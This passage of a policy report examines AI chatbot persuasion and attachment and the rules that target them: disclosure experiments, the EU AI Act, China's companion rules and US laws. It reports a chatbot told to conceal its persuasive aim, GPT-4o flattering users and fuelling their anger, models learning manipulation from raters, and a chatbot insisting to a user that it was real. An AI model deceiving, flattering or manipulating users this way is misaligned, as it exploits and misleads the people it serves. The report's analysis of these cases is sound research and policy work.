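The AI label failed mainly because it told people what they already knew. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the control group remembered a label they had not been shown. Participants did notice the real label, since 97.8% of those who saw only the AI label recalled it correctly.

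The intent disclosure gave people new information. In response, they silently argued more with the chatbot, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot 5 points colder, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. They still wrote slightly more messages than the control group.

Identity labels seem to do equally little to make written messages less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about policies. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average. Most people believed the label they were given, but opinions moved by about the same amount whether the label attributed the text to an AI or a human expert, with no significant difference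 between the two.

Ballot and colleagues found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they thought it was an AI than when they thought it was human, but a label can correct only people who mistake an AI for a human. It would have been useful in the AI Security Institute's deception games, but is much less useful to someone who has opened ChatGPT on purpose.

Even the intent disclosure left about half of the opinion change in place, and its effect may be smaller in practice. People may stop noticing it after repeated conversations. Participants who had just read that a chatbot was meant to change their minds may also have under-reported how far it succeeded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model with one style of argument, and chose policies on which Hackenburg's chatbots had been relatively persuasive. They also disclosed the goal, the method and the order to conceal the goal together,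 so people may have been put off mostly by the attempted concealment. On the other hand, disclosure could work better outside the experiment, where people can ignore a campaign's message once they learn its purpose. The experiment couldn't measure that benefit because it required at least two rounds of chat.

In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly change choices, so a useful disclosure may have to explain the method as well as the motive. But a dishonest operator can state a false purpose, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

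Unplanned influence is a harder problem, because there may be no intent to disclose. GPT-4o fuelled its users' anger in April 2025, though nobody had instructed it to. An accurate summary of its instructions would have made it look harmless and given users no more reason to doubt its praise.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, contains two bans that deal directly with these effects. The first bans harmful manipulation through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. A system breaks this ban if its techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The second bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm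 is likely. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5 of the AI Act can cover manipulation that nobody planned. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, this can include cases where a model learns manipulative techniques from its training data or because human raters approve of them. Models learn to flatter in a similar way. However, the Commission exempts merely incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate preventive measures, and it excludes minor influence altogether.

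*Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes among its examples chatbots that promote self-harm and an AI toy that encourages children to complete dangerous challenges. A chatbot that made millions of people slightly less willing to apologise would almost certainly be legal. Article 5 therefore addresses severe cases of manipulation and delusion much better than small effects across a whole population.

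Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments made in July 2026 gave companies more time to add machine-readable marks to the output of older systems, but didn't delay the duty to inform users, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duty doesn't apply when it is obvious that the user is interacting with an AI, but the European Commission (2026) limits this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. A notice that appears only in the terms and conditions is not enough.

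The Commission's guidelines require a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems likely to be confused about it. Wongbandue repeatedly asked the chatbot Big sis Billie about its nature, and a small label at the top of the screen would not have met this requirement while the chatbot was assuring him that it was real. The guidelines also say that AI companions and systems that deal with vulnerable people will probably need periodic reminders, but warn that people stop noticing reminders they see too often.

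Article 50's stated purpose is to help people calibrate their trust in AI and avoid relying on it too much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result suggests that an identity label alone will rarely do this for people who already know they are talking to an AI. Under the guidelines, AI agents that act for someone, for example by negotiating a contract, must also disclose whom they represent, which is a little closer to intent disclosure. But naming the sponsor may not be enough either. Everyone in the British experiment knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, and it still moved opinions by about 13 points without the fuller disclosure.

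Neither article directly addresses attachment unless it leads to significant harm through manipulation or exploitation. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the consumer organisation BEUC, highlights gaps in how EU law protects people who have lasting, relationship-like interactions with chatbots. The report draws on tests of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI.

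### China's rules on emotional interaction

China directly regulates emotional attachment to AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures on 10 April 2026 that took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, general question-answering and work assistants are exempt unless they provide such interaction.

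Several provisions match effects that researchers have measured. In the full text, as translated by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), they include the following:

- Article 8 bans pandering to users so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests.
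- Article 10 forbids companies to make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or creating dependence a goal of the service.
- Article 13 requires companies to intervene when a user is clearly in danger of suicide, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services.
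- Article 18 requires companies to tell users that they are interacting with an AI, to remind them prominently if they show signs of dependence, and to draw attention to the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- Article 19 requires an easy way to leave, and forbids a chatbot to keep someone talking after they have asked to stop.
- Article 20 requires advance notice before a service closes, where possible.

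Article 8 is unusual because it covers flattery, attachment and spillover in one sentence. It will also be difficult to enforce, because a regulator would have to show that a chatbot damaged someone's friendships, and even year-long surveys can't establish whether heavy use causes isolation or results from it. Article 19 is much easier to check, because an inspector can try to leave a chat and see whether the chatbot allows it.

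The measures also require a company to assess its service's safety before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, their ages, and how the company handles emergencies and complaints. Provincial authorities receive the reports, which could give regulators information that outside researchers rarely get. But the measures don't require a comparison group, so the reports may describe heavy or distressed users without showing how the chatbot affected them.

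The exemption for general assistants could leave a large gap, because most people who used AI for companionship in the British survey by Kirk and colleagues used a general assistant rather than a companion app. The Chinese definition depends on whether a service provides continuing emotional interaction. A regulator could argue that this includes a general assistant that people confide in every night, though the company could reply that it sells a work tool.

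The fines under China's rules are small for large companies. They reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations and 200,000 yuan where someone's life or health has suffered, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The power to shut down a service is a stronger deterrent. The measures bar companions from manipulating users, but they also serve political ends. Article 8 bans content that violates "socialist core values", which limits what companions can tell users about their government.

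### American laws

In the United States, the first laws on AI companions came from the states. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to tell users at the start of an interaction that the companion is not human, and to repeat this at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The notice at the start is required no more than once a day. Companies must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

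California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human when a reasonable person could think otherwise. Companies must also have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue, which may worry companies more than enforcement by a regulator with many other duties would.

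Both laws address immediate danger and the risk that users will mistake a chatbot for a human. Neither limits how warm or flattering a chatbot can be with adults or requires a company to measure whether its users become dependent.

Federal bills would add stricter rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and require chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, making it easier to sue over harm they cause. Product liability could in principle cover effects that no legislator has thought of, because a court can consider any harm that a defective design has caused. But plaintiffs have to prove what caused the harm in their own case, which is easier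 for sudden harm with a clear record than for gradual changes in behaviour.

### Changing the design

Companies could also limit these effects without waiting for a law, most obviously by using fewer human-like cues. Users might lose little. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the cold AI as helpful as the warm one and became less attached to it. Making a model less warm could also make it more accurate and less sycophantic, judging by the training experiments of Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher.

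However, slightly toning down an extremely warm companion might make people more attached to it, because attachment peaked at moderate warmth in Kirk's trial. Removing a name or a portrait would probably achieve less than changing how the model replies. Reducing human-like cues would also do little to limit reliance that comes from confiding in an AI, or persuasion that comes from its arguments.

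Break reminders can also miss people who become attached to an AI while using it only briefly each day. Participants in Kirk's trial talked with the AI for five to ten minutes a day, and those in the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues averaged about five. They would not normally have seen a reminder set for 30 minutes, let alone two or three hours, yet some became more attached over the month. Such reminders are better suited to people who talk through the night, including some of those in the case reports on delusions, though a pop-up may not persuade someone in that state to go to bed.

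The content of the reminder also matters. Someone absorbed in a conversation may not have noticed that two hours have passed, but they usually know they are talking to an AI. A reminder that "this is an AI" might even hurt a lonely person who has just confided something painful. Companies could test this by randomly assigning users to different reminders, or none, and asking them a month later how they spend their evenings.

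Letting users choose the tone would allow for different preferences, so a programmer could have a terse assistant and a widower a chatty one. But people choose what appeals to them now, and the appeal of a warm AI fades. The people who choose the warmest setting may also be the most likely to become dependent. A company could reduce this risk by starting everyone on a fairly neutral setting and asking again after a few weeks. It should also make sure that a setting described as a change of tone doesn't make the model agree with more false beliefs.

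### Benefits and cultural differences

Critics of restrictions can point out that companion chatbots relieve loneliness for a while and that persuasive chatbots can talk people out of dangerous beliefs about vaccines. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise that disclosing a chatbot's intent could also weaken useful persuasion. If disclosure halved the effect of a public health chatbot, as it did for their campaign chatbot, some people who would otherwise have changed their minds would go unvaccinated. Disclosure would benefit people it helped to resist a bad argument, but the experiment can't show how many people benefited in this way, because it measured how far opinions moved and not whether they became more accurate.

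One reply is that a health service can be open about its purpose, and would probably lose more trust if people discovered it had hidden that purpose. Another is that most current rules leave adults free to use companions. The outright bans apply to severe manipulation, dependence that damages real relationships, and certain services for minors. China's rules even encourage companionship for the elderly, according to *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026). The case for limiting warmth itself is weaker. Kirk and colleagues found no lasting gain in well-being from a warm AI, but no average loss either, and an adult may reasonably want a pleasant conversation that does them no lasting good.

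Cultural differences could make one set of rules a poor fit for some countries. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, human-like design seemed to please Brazilian users and put off Japanese ones, so a fixed list of banned cues could remove something valued in one country to solve a problem found mainly in another. Pi and colleagues favour rules based on outcomes, such as effects on behaviour and well-being. These would let companies use different designs in different places, but would require much better measurement than most companies now do. The EU largely lets companies choose the form of its AI notice, and the European Commission asks them to consider cultural and linguistic factors when judging whether people will realise they are talking to an AI.

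The evidence for such differences is weak, but because they are possible, the results on disclosure, which come from Britain and the United States, may not apply elsewhere. People who trust campaigns less might resist a chatbot before anyone discloses its intent, and people used to personal sales pitches might ignore the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr collected their data in six days, so researchers elsewhere could test this fairly quickly.
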